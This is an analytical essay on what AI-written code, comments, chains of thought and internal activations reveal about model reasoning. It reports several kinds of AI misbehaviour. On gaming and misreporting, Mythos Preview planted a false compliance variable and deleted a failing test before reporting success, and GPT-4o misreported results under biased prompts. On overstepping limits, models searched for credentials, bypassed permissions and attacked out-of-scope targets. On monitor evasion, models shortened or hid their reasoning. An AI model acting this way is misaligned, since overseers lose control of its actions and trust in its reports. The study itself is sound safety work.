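Measuring the effect of the reasoning itself requires giving the same monitor the same actions with and without the chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made this comparison in a security simulation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, the monitor was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and it reviewed records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the action log and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

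Exame adds that OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse. The monitor may have accepted GPT-6 Astra's explanations, as the judge did with the database connector, or the long reasoning may have made the important actions harder to find. AISI also warned that models from the same family may miss the same problems. AISI couldn't easily check this, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

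A higher miss rate doesn't establish that the fuller record was less informative. The monitor might also have accused fewer innocent runs. Suppose, with invented rates, that it wrongly flagged 10% of innocent runs from the log alone but only 2% when it could read the reasoning too:

| Material | Ratio when the monitor flags a run | Ratio when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.81 / 0.10 = 8.1 | 0.19 / 0.90 ≈ 0.21 |
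| Actions and reasoning | 0.49 / 0.02 = 24.5 | 0.51 / 0.98 ≈ 0.52 |

On these numbers, if the monitor reads the reasoning, a flag is stronger evidence of a violation, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that there was none. If false alarms stayed the same or rose, reading the reasoning would have made the monitor worse. The increase in missed violations from 19% to 51% is bad either way for someone who mainly wants to avoid missing them, as in most security work.

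The result doesn't generalise to all monitoring. Exame also mentions tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they missed when they saw only the actions.

The chain of thought can also provide evidence that actions don't. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes another set of AISI simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions alone showed that the model had crossed the boundary. But in its reasoning, the model often recognised where the boundary was, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Zhong and colleagues lacked this kind of evidence about the database connector.

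The chain of thought isn't always available. Financial Express reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks, at its highest reasoning settings, contained no chain of thought, only the commands the model sent to its tools. An observer could still have seen these attacks in the log of commands.

### Text that a model can shape to order

A comment's value as evidence also depends on how easily the model could have written something else. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this for reasoning. The researchers took problems from existing benchmarks, including software tasks, and added an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid a certain word, write only in lower case or add a given word to every sentence. They defined controllability as the share of chains of thought in which the model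 followed the instruction.

Thirteen reasoning models scored low on following instructions about their chain of thought. OpenAI reports scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models, while The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both may be right, since that model was about a year old by then and OpenAI may not have counted it as current. When the instructions applied to the final output instead, the models obeyed them 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, according to The Decoder.

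The models generally understood what they had to do. GPT-5.2 was told not to use the word "XOR". It used the word several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. Reinforcement learning cut one small model's score to less than a tenth of what it had been. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most about four percentage points. The researchers don't know why control was so low.

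Comments and identifiers are part of the final output, so a model can probably control them on instruction more reliably than its chain of thought. This makes them weaker evidence of its internal reasoning, because they may reflect instructions, as they do when a model follows a style guide.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model left to itself admits to copying test answers in 60% of the cases where it does so, and never makes a false admission. A missing admission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for copying, and lowers a belief of 50% to 29%. Now suppose the model is under an instruction, which the reader can't see, to write only about what the function is for. If it obeys with probability *c*, the ratio becomes

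*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.4

For a comment, *c* might be 0.6, within the range for final outputs in March. The ratio is then 0.76, and the reader should still put the chance of copying at 43%. For a chain of thought with *c* at 0.05, the ratio is 0.43 and the chance falls to 30%, almost as low as it would be without the instruction.

The test measured whether models can control the form of a text when a user asks them to, not whether a model with its own reasons for hiding something would manage to. OpenAI describes the tasks as stand-ins for that second question. A model that can shape its comments hasn't necessarily shaped them to mislead, but shaped and spontaneous comments can look the same to a reader. Chains of thought had a further advantage because the stronger models often mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, even when told not to, while a comment written to fit a style guide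 doesn't usually mention the guide.

This contrast is considerably weaker in later models. Financial Express summarises new results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra's score falls within the March range for final outputs, but the comparison is loose because the models and text lengths differ. With *c* at 0.6, the calculation above gives the same result for a chain of thought as for a comment.

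OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote a much shorter one, and its monitorability fell further when they instructed it to evade the monitor. The March finding that reasoning was hard to control therefore may not hold for newer models.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model Sol were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work. In a coding task, the obstacle might be a test that the model's code never passed. A reviewer could miss the failure by reading only the report, but could find it by running the tests.

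## What can be inferred from the program itself, whatever its comments say?

Running a program gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on how the model described it. That evidence comes from the program's executable structure, meaning the parts that a computer acts on, such as conditions, loops, stored values and calls to other functions. Here is a complete and correct coin function (invented):

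```python
def min_coins(coins, amount):
    # Store the fewest coins for every amount up to the target.
    best = [0] + [amount + 1] * amount
    for coin in coins:
        for total in range(coin, amount + 1):
            best[total] = min(best[total], best[total - coin] + 1)
    if best[amount] > amount:
        return -1
    return best[amount]
```

Deleting the comment or renaming `best` to `penalty` throughout doesn't change the function's result for any input. Python has a few exceptions. For example, renaming `amount` would break any code that passes the value by that name.

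Deleting the `if` branch changes the results, but only for some inputs. With coins of 1, 2 and 5 and an amount of 12, the function still returns 3. With only a 2 coin and an amount of 3, it returns 4, its internal marker for "not reachable", when it should return -1. A branch can therefore matter even if most tests never show it. Some branches do nothing, like the pointless `else` statements that models added when Wang and colleagues rewarded them for it, but a reviewer can discover that by deleting them.

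### Stored test answers

The coin function that stored the answers to its three tests looks suspicious regardless of its comment, but how suspicious it should look depends on how often the same structure appears in programs that weren't written to fit their tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a table of the exact test inputs appears in 40% of solutions written to fit the tests and 1% of other solutions. The likelihood ratio is then 40. If a reviewer initially put the chance of a fitted solution at 10%, the prior odds are 1/9. Finding the table multiplies these odds by 40, giving 40/9, or a probability of about 82%.

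This ratio is much higher than the 1.5 for the "dynamic programming" comment. A model can put a conventional comment above any program without affecting the results, but a general solution rarely needs the tests' exact inputs. The ratio also depends on the task. A legitimate function that returns the number of days in a month may well store all twelve answers, and any test of it will use inputs from that table.

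A missing table is weak evidence of honesty, because a solution can be fitted to the tests in other ways. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.99, or about 0.61, which lowers the reviewer's estimate only from 10% to 6%.

Hidden tests, which use inputs the model hasn't seen, can check the inference. Suppose that, among programs with such a table, 98% of the fitted ones and 10% of the honest ones fail at least one hidden test. A failure has a ratio of 9.8 and raises the reviewer's 82% to about 98%. If the program passes every hidden test, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.90 and the probability falls to 9%. A program that passes every visible test but fails nearly every hidden one was probably fitted to the visible tests, while an honest program with a bug is more likely to fail on one kind of input, such as an amount of zero.

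Well-chosen tests can also distinguish between methods. A function that always takes the largest coin that fits will pass many tests with coins of 1, 2 and 5 but fail the earlier example with coins of 1, 3 and 4. Two correct methods give the same answers, but a reviewer can tell them apart by timing them. A function that tries every combination of coins slows down sharply as the amount grows, whereas the table method's running time grows roughly in proportion to the amount.

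Passing hidden tests shows only that the program is general. The models copied solutions that Wang and colleagues had planted in the prompts, and those solutions would have passed too.

### One program, several origins

Suppose a model writes a correct merge sort, a standard routine that splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. A reader can confirm from the code that it is a merge sort and work out how long it will take on a long list. But the model may have recalled the routine from its training data, derived it from the idea of dividing up the work, or copied it from a file in the prompt. If all three would produce the same code, the code isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

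An unusual structure can narrow down how the model produced the program. For example, if a program's merging step also counts something specific to the user's problem, the model probably didn't recall the whole program, although it may have combined two familiar pieces.

A model can also write an algorithm without being able to carry it out. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the largest models wrote programs that passed all the tests for most of a benchmark's short Python problems, but models did poorly when asked what an existing program would output. Later models predict outputs much better, but the result shows that a model can write working code without this ability.

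The program's structure is even weaker evidence of motive. A table of test answers may be equally common in reward hacks and in placeholders the user asked for, and failed hidden tests don't distinguish the two.

### Sorting programs by their structure

A program's structure is better evidence of what kind of solution it contains. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, tested how good this evidence is. They had five models write Python programs to solve maths problems and sorted the programs into six classes. Some programs, for example, called a library function for the relevant concept, while others tried every possible value. They classed a program as "No Logic" if it returned a result with no executable steps leading to it, even if its comments worked through the whole problem.

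Al-Khalili and colleagues trained a small classifier on counts of structural features, such as function calls, loops and variables that the program defined but never used. The classifier had no access to the wording of the comments or the meaning of the names. It agreed with human labels 81% of the time, compared with 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which read the full programs. o3-mini recognised only 37% of the No Logic programs, and it tended to wrongly treat lines that only copied numbers from the question as part of the working.

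The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier was trained on 210 labelled programs while o3-mini was given only written descriptions of the classes. The test set had 90 programs, so the gap is about seven programs. The classifier also found only 16% of the disorganised programs, whose steps don't fit together. Recognising those often requires understanding what the code means.

When StarCoder2, an open model, wrote programs for a set of school-level problems, 16% were "No Logic" programs, which give a bare number without any working. These were right 61.5% of the time, while its programs that called a relevant library function were right 48% of the time. On harder problems, the figures were 46.1% and 10%. Al-Khalili and colleagues take this as a sign that models had memorised answers. That may be right, but a bare number looks the same whether the network recalled it or calculated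 it, and StarCoder2 may have skipped the working mainly on problems it found easy.

One of their examples shows how structure can reveal that a step is missing. The question describes two numbers that add up to 12, one twice as large as the other, and asks for their greatest common divisor. The program stores 4 and 8 and passes them to a library function. Neither number appears in the question, so the model must have obtained them before or while writing the program, but the program doesn't show how.

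### Programs that calculate the answer

In the cases so far, the user wanted the program itself. A model can also write a program to answer a question, which links the text much more closely to the answer. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of this approach, known as program-aided reasoning, in *PAL*. They showed OpenAI's Codex a few worked problems with the steps written in Python and the final answers left out. Codex then wrote a program for a new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it to get the answer.

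In one problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores these numbers and has the interpreter multiply the number of bagels by the price and subtract the result from her starting money.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Codex solved 72.0% when it wrote code for an interpreter to run and 65.6% with a chain of thought in prose. When it had to write the code and then state the result itself, with no interpreter, it solved only 23.2%, little better than the 19.7% it solved when it answered immediately. Gao and colleagues also replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex still solved 61.2% with the interpreter, but only 23.1% with prose.

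Removing the comments from the example programs slightly lowered Codex's scores on two reasoning tasks. Also replacing the variable names with random characters lowered the scores further, to below those with prose examples, although neither change would affect how an interpreter runs the programs.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023) explicitly divides the work between a language model and a solver. The model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and the solver follows fixed rules to work out the answer from that chain. Combined with a method that samples several solutions and compares their answers, this approach gave the best results at the time on 7 of 10 datasets, among methods that show the model only a few examples.

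The program is a faithful account of how the solver calculated the answer, because the solver used nothing else. Anyone who changes a number in it can trace exactly how the result changes. This meets the standard for perfect step-by-step reasoning in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), which requires the solution to depend only on the written steps and not on the original problem.

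*Logic-LM* (2023), which applies a similar method to logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is unnecessary under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which doesn't require correctness. If the model misreads the question and writes a program for a different one, the solver still follows that program, and the program shows exactly where the wrong answer came from.

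But the program doesn't show how the model chose it. A neural network translated the problem into code, and that step is as hidden as it is in ordinary code generation. The model may have understood the bagel problem, recognised a familiar type of problem, or started from an answer and written a calculation that produces it.

The guarantee also covers only the lines that the solver runs. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a later method called Chain of Code, in which a model mixes working code with informal pseudo-code for steps that are hard to program. A language model, instead of the interpreter, produces the values of the informal lines, so the text no longer fully accounts for those values.

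### Code that confirms an answer the model already has

Newer systems often alternate between prose and code, running several short programs before answering. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sorts these programs by what they contribute. Some search through many possibilities, some do arithmetic once the model has identified what to compute, and some only check a result the model has already derived in prose. A program that only checks a result accurately shows a calculation that took place, but the model might have given the same answer without it.

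Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, describe this as a common weakness. Another is that a model makes an arithmetic mistake in prose and copies the wrong value into its program. The interpreter cannot detect the mistake, so a reader who trusts the result because a computer calculated it may be misled. Hwang et al. trained two small models, called THINC, to write one brief plan in prose and do everything else in code.

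The THINC paper measures success by how often the final answer appeared in the output of at least one program. On competition maths, the rate was 99.2% for the larger THINC model, compared with 88.4% and 74.3% for two earlier systems, ReTool and rStar2. A low rate shows that many answers didn't come directly from the interpreter. A high rate is harder to interpret, because a program that only confirms an answer will also print it. THINC's format gives the model fewer chances to reach an answer outside a program, since it can't write prose between programs, but it could still do so in its opening plan.

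Comments also kept some of the role that prose had lost. In one published example, THINC had to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal *a* + *b* + *ab* for two different positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. Its first program stopped each inner loop once the total passed 100, with a comment that this might be premature. The next program opened with a comment that the stop was justified because the total always rises with *b*. Hwang and colleagues call this a self-correction, but the first program had stopped at the right point too, and both programs returned the correct answer, 70. Someone who read only the comments might think the model had fixed a bug.

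### Suggested answers

If a program fixes how the answer is calculated, requiring a model to write a program might protect it from biased prompts. Researchers tested this in an informal experiment on GPT-4o (GPT-4 in one line of their write-up), using 500 multiple-choice maths questions. The model answered each question both by reasoning in prose and by writing and running Python. It used each method with an ordinary prompt and with one in which the user suggested an answer.

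| Method | Ordinary prompt | Suggested answer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 88.2% | 83.0% | 5.2 points |
| Python | 95.8% | 90.7% | 5.1 points |

Code made the model more accurate but didn't make the suggestion less harmful. The suggestion increased the error rate proportionally more with code, from 4.2% to 9.3%. With only 500 questions, however, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect from code.

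When the suggestion swayed GPT-4o, the program was usually correct or nearly so, and the model misreported the result. One question asked for the chance that a random choice of four students from a class of 28 would include at least two of the top three in geography. The code correctly gave about 0.0452, which matched the correct option, 37/819. GPT-4o then reported this result as 51/3448, the suggested answer, which equals about 0.0148. The program explains the 0.0452 but not the fraction that the user received. A reviewer could catch this kind of failure by converting the fraction to a decimal and comparing it with the program's output.

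The other kind is harder to catch. In a question about a row of red and blue lava lamps, GPT-4o wrote a program that misrepresented the problem and gave 0.5, the suggested answer, instead of the correct 7/20. This time the program's output matched the model's answer, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

The size of the effect may depend on the questions and the models. In further tests, a suggestion lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 82% to 76.5%, and that of GPT-3.5-turbo on the maths questions from 55% to 50%. Both drops are much smaller than the 36% that Turpin and colleagues found with older models and other tasks.

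Newer tests of biased prompts have focused on prose. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed a user's suggestion 45.5% of the time, more often than they followed any other kind of hint, and acknowledged it at a rate of 43.6%. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compares biased answers given with and without a chain of thought. Neither comparison shows whether running code would protect a current model from biased prompts.

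Newer evidence indicates that models override correct results even when nobody suggests an answer. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 cases in which open models had combined reasoning with code. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For every pairing of the four models and four datasets, at least 15% of errors came from ignoring a correct output. In one case, the code correctly gave 17 for the square of the shortest distance from a curve to the origin, but the model answered 18.

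The problem may extend beyond maths. *CodeV* (2025) studied models that write code to examine images, and found that one of them, Thyme, used its tools faithfully less than 10% of the time. Thyme seldom used the tools, and some of its uses were decorative.

GPT-4o might therefore have misreported some results without any suggestion. The fall in accuracy shows that the suggestion made errors more common, but not which errors it caused. GPT-4o also got 4.2% of the questions wrong with code and an ordinary prompt, so the lava lamp program could have been an ordinary misunderstanding. To find out, someone would have to ask the question many times, with and without the user's suggestion of one half, and compare how often the faulty program appeared.

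## What do measurements inside the model show when set beside the code?

When researchers can't tell from a program why the model wrote it, as with GPT-4o's lava lamps, those with access to the model's network can look for more evidence in its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. A single token can have thousands of activations in every layer, so researchers need tools to interpret them. They mainly use probes, sparse autoencoders and activation verbalisers, each of which can mislead in a different way.

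### Probes

Imani and colleagues detected comments with probes, which are small classifiers that look for one chosen property in a model's activations. To build a probe for special-casing, for example, researchers would collect some functions that special-case their tests and some that don't. They would run the model on each function, record the activations *h* at a chosen layer and token, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

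score = *w* · *h* + *b*

is positive for the special-cased functions and negative for the others. For a new function, they would record the activations again and check the sign of the score.

Like the probes for comments, this probe might be detecting something else, such as the length of the function. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers also choose the property in advance, so a probe won't reveal anything they didn't think to look for.

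In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether a model's code works. They had three open models write ten solutions to each problem in two sets of short programming exercises, then ran tests to see which were correct. They trained the probes on one set and evaluated them on the other, so a probe couldn't succeed just by fitting particular problems.

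The best token to probe differed between models. For DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, it was the last token of the whole answer, while for Code Llama it was the last token of the code. In Magicoder, the probe on the last token did better in deeper layers, with an F1 score of 0.69 at the final layer, 40% higher than at the first.

That F1 score is more useful for comparing layers than for judging how good the probe is. About 73% of Magicoder's solutions to the second set were correct. If correct code is the positive class, labeling every solution correct would give an F1 score of about 0.84.

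No single layer or token was best for every model, so Vu and colleagues built AutoProbe, which learns how much weight to give each one. It was up to 18% more accurate than the best earlier method of this kind at predicting whether code was secure. On more complex code, it was up to 111% better than other methods at predicting whether the program would work, although a relative gain that large may reflect the weakest competitor's poor performance as much as AutoProbe's strength.

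Activations therefore carry some information about whether a program works, even when its comments don't. But hard problems lead to more wrong solutions and probably also to different activations, so a probe could do well just by detecting difficulty. Its success doesn't show that the model "knew" its code was broken. In Magicoder, the signal was comparatively strong even at the first token of the answer, before the model had written the program. At the last token, the network has processed the entire program, so the signal there may reflect the finished text and have played no part in writing it.

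### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in activations without anyone choosing a property first. It is a second, much simpler network that converts the activations *h* into a longer list of numbers *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list. In a common version,

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and *ĥ* is the rebuilt version of *h*. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

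‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Because few entries are used for each token, an entry tends to specialise in one recognisable concept. Researchers call each entry a feature. They read the texts that activate it most strongly, check which tokens it makes more likely, and label it accordingly, for example as "security bypass".

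A feature's label is an interpretation, and it can be wrong or too specific. A feature labelled "deception" may also be active when the model is only reading about deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search that flagged training transcripts in which a feature of interest was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. To filter out such cases, the researchers used Claude to group the flagged transcripts, then discarded the groups in which the model was just reading about the concept or writing fiction. They reviewed the most worrying ones by hand.

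A threshold like that will flag about 1% of transcripts resembling the comparison set, even if none of them involves deception. Suppose, with invented figures, that one transcript in 1,000 involves deception and the feature catches 90% of those. A flag would then raise the probability of deception from 0.1% to about 8%, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

In one of the flagged transcripts, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong. That interpretation depends on the label, which comes from other texts that activate the feature. Here the feature may have been responding to something milder, such as departing from an implied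 rule.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by strengthening or weakening it while the model runs, much as Imani and colleagues did with the internal signal for comments. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening the feature reduced the searching, and the model did the task by ordinary means instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model often declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. An active feature for risky code is therefore poor evidence that the model was inclined to take the risk.

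### Activation verbalisers

An activation verbaliser turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains one. The verbaliser begins as a copy of the model being studied. It receives the activations from one token in place of a word in its input, and writes a few short passages about them. A reconstructor, made from the earlier layers of another copy, then tries to recover the original activations from those passages alone.

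The researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close. They measure success by

share explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their verbalisers reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

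A description can score well without being true or even readable. To get readable descriptions, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus pieces of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each piece stopped. Opus saw the text but no activations, so the verbaliser began by imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

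Verbalisers also produce false statements. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, its verbaliser wrongly described the text as mentioning a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description also tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this effect was too noisy to check individual claims.

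All these checks compare a description with the text the model was reading. There is no similar way to look up what a model intended, so the error rate for claims about intentions is unknown. A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can also output inferences that the activations don't contain. Probes and sparse autoencoders do much simpler calculations and have less capacity to do this.

The best evidence that verbalisers can reveal something the model is using comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the verbaliser's descriptions. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbaliser's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and used the reconstructor to convert this edit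 into a change in the activations. When they applied that change at a single token of the prompt, the model gave odd numbers more often, a larger effect than a random change had. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

Verbalisers can also help explain why a model's answer differs from what its code returned. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

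The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before running the tool. To check this, the researchers estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned anything and, by their estimate, contributed more than a feature for the tool's result. The transcript alone could not have shown that the model already had an answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

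### A false marker and a plausible comment

Anthropic used these tools to examine cases where Mythos Preview broke rules. In one training task, the model had instructions not to use macros (small programs that automate steps in an application), Python or scripts, but it used macros anyway. At the top of its script it defined a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, that the script never used.

Anyone reading the script could see that the variable's name was false and that it did nothing, but it is harder to tell why the model wrote it. The model may have meant to mislead an automatic checker, or the variable could have been left over from an abandoned plan to follow the instructions, like the false comment in the coin function.

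The verbaliser's descriptions favour the interpretation that the model was trying to mislead. At the tokens that spelled out the variable, they included "compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and elsewhere they mentioned what a grader would probably check. The model's own text never mentioned grading. The case therefore resembles those in which a model's chain of thought showed no sign of reward hacking, except that here the code contained a clue.

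Anthropic did not test whether this internal content about graders affected what the model wrote. Researchers could test this as in the odd-number experiment, by editing the checker out of the descriptions, making the corresponding change to the activations, and seeing whether the model still wrote the variable.

The verbaliser may also have guessed the variable's purpose from context. The activations probably contained information about both the variable's name and the ban on macros, which would be enough to guess that the variable was there to fool a checker. The theme recurred at several tokens, which makes a chance invention unlikely, but the same clues would have been available at each of them. A useful control would be to show the model the same script and present it as someone else's work. If the verbaliser produced similar descriptions, they would be evidence of how a language model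 interprets the variable, and much weaker evidence of why this one wrote it.

Even so, there are few honest reasons to include an unused variable that falsely indicates compliance. Judging from the code alone, an attempt to mislead was fairly likely, and the verbaliser's output makes it somewhat more likely.

In the other case, the model's comment would be much harder for a reader to question. An earlier version of Mythos Preview needed to edit some files but lacked permission. It found a way around the restriction and designed the workaround to switch itself off after use, which helped hide what the model had done. In a comment, the model wrote that switching the workaround off would keep later comparisons of the files clean.

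The explanation was technically plausible, and tidier comparisons may have been one of the effects. But it did not mention that the model had bypassed a restriction, which is what a reviewer would most want to know. Features for strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the cleanup, and the verbaliser described the cleanup as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was also active while the model wrote part of the workaround.

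Another session with an early version of the model shows that features like these are not enough to establish an intention to deceive. A safety classifier had blocked the model from putting a risky setting in a script. The model left the setting out and wrote a comment telling the user to add it when starting the program. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy were active as it wrote the comment, even though the comment openly described the workaround. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

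The evidence is stronger for the file permissions, because the features and the verbaliser gave consistent results. But the two aren't independent, since both interpret the model's own activations. If those activations contained the idea of avoiding detection merely because the code would have that effect, both tools could pick it up, whether or not the idea was the model's reason for writing the code. The model had also called its approach "sneaky" in its own text. A reviewer would therefore have had grounds to doubt the comment without any measurements, but only if they could see the whole transcript and not just the code.

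The tools can also disagree. In another training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens. The researchers found an active sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. They trust the verbaliser here because it mentioned grading so often, and suspect that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't representing the concept.

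Anthropic says that unspoken reasoning about graders and attempts to cover up wrongdoing are both rare, and it did not observe these cover-ups in the final version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also trained the model, built the tools and selected the examples. Both cases come from transcripts in which the model had already broken a rule, so they can't show how often concealment features are active when the model writes an honest comment. Without that rate, readers can't calculate how much more suspicious an active feature should make them.

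### A wrong explanation without deceit

A model can also misdescribe its own computation even when there is no reason to conceal it. In a 2025 study, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model described carrying the one, but measurements showed a different method. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit using a learned association between numbers ending in 6 and 9 and a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

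The model wrote the explanation later, when the user asked how it had got the answer, and it did so in the same way as it writes any other text. Its training data contains many descriptions of carrying the one, but none of the shortcuts inside this particular network, which developed because they helped the model predict the right digits. To lie about its method, the model would have needed access to the real one in a form it could report, and nothing in the example suggests that it had this.

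The same thing could happen in code. Suppose a model writes this line (an invented example):

```python
total = 95  # 36 + 59: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9
```

A reviewer can use the comment to check the total, but if the model added the numbers as Haiku did, the comment doesn't describe how the network arrived at 95.

A model's written steps match its computation in some cases but not others. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the measurements showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the measurements suggested that it had guessed.

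Models may also have more than one unusual way to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating positions on this curve, which they call the "Clock" algorithm. As a rough analogy, starting at 0 on a dial with ten marks and moving 6 marks, then 9 more, ends at 5, the last digit of 15. If they are right, a model of this kind that explained its addition as carrying the one would also be describing a correct method that it hadn't used.

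### Which internal contents can reach words

If Haiku couldn't report how it added, it would help to know which parts of a model's computation it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal content that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the tokens that the model writes then or later, averaged over a thousand pieces of text. For activations *h*, it gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

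lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here *J* is the average effect of that layer on the final one, and *W* is the model's usual conversion from its final activations to token scores. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activations would tend to make the model write, at that position or later.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this content affects what a model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly in the lens just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

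They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens picks up and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little direct influence on what it can output about that concept.

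The model can still use information that it can't report at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages with line breaks at a fixed width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". They then replaced internal counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. The model now answered "65", but the same replacement didn't change where it broke lines when continuing the text. The pattern held across 11 passages.

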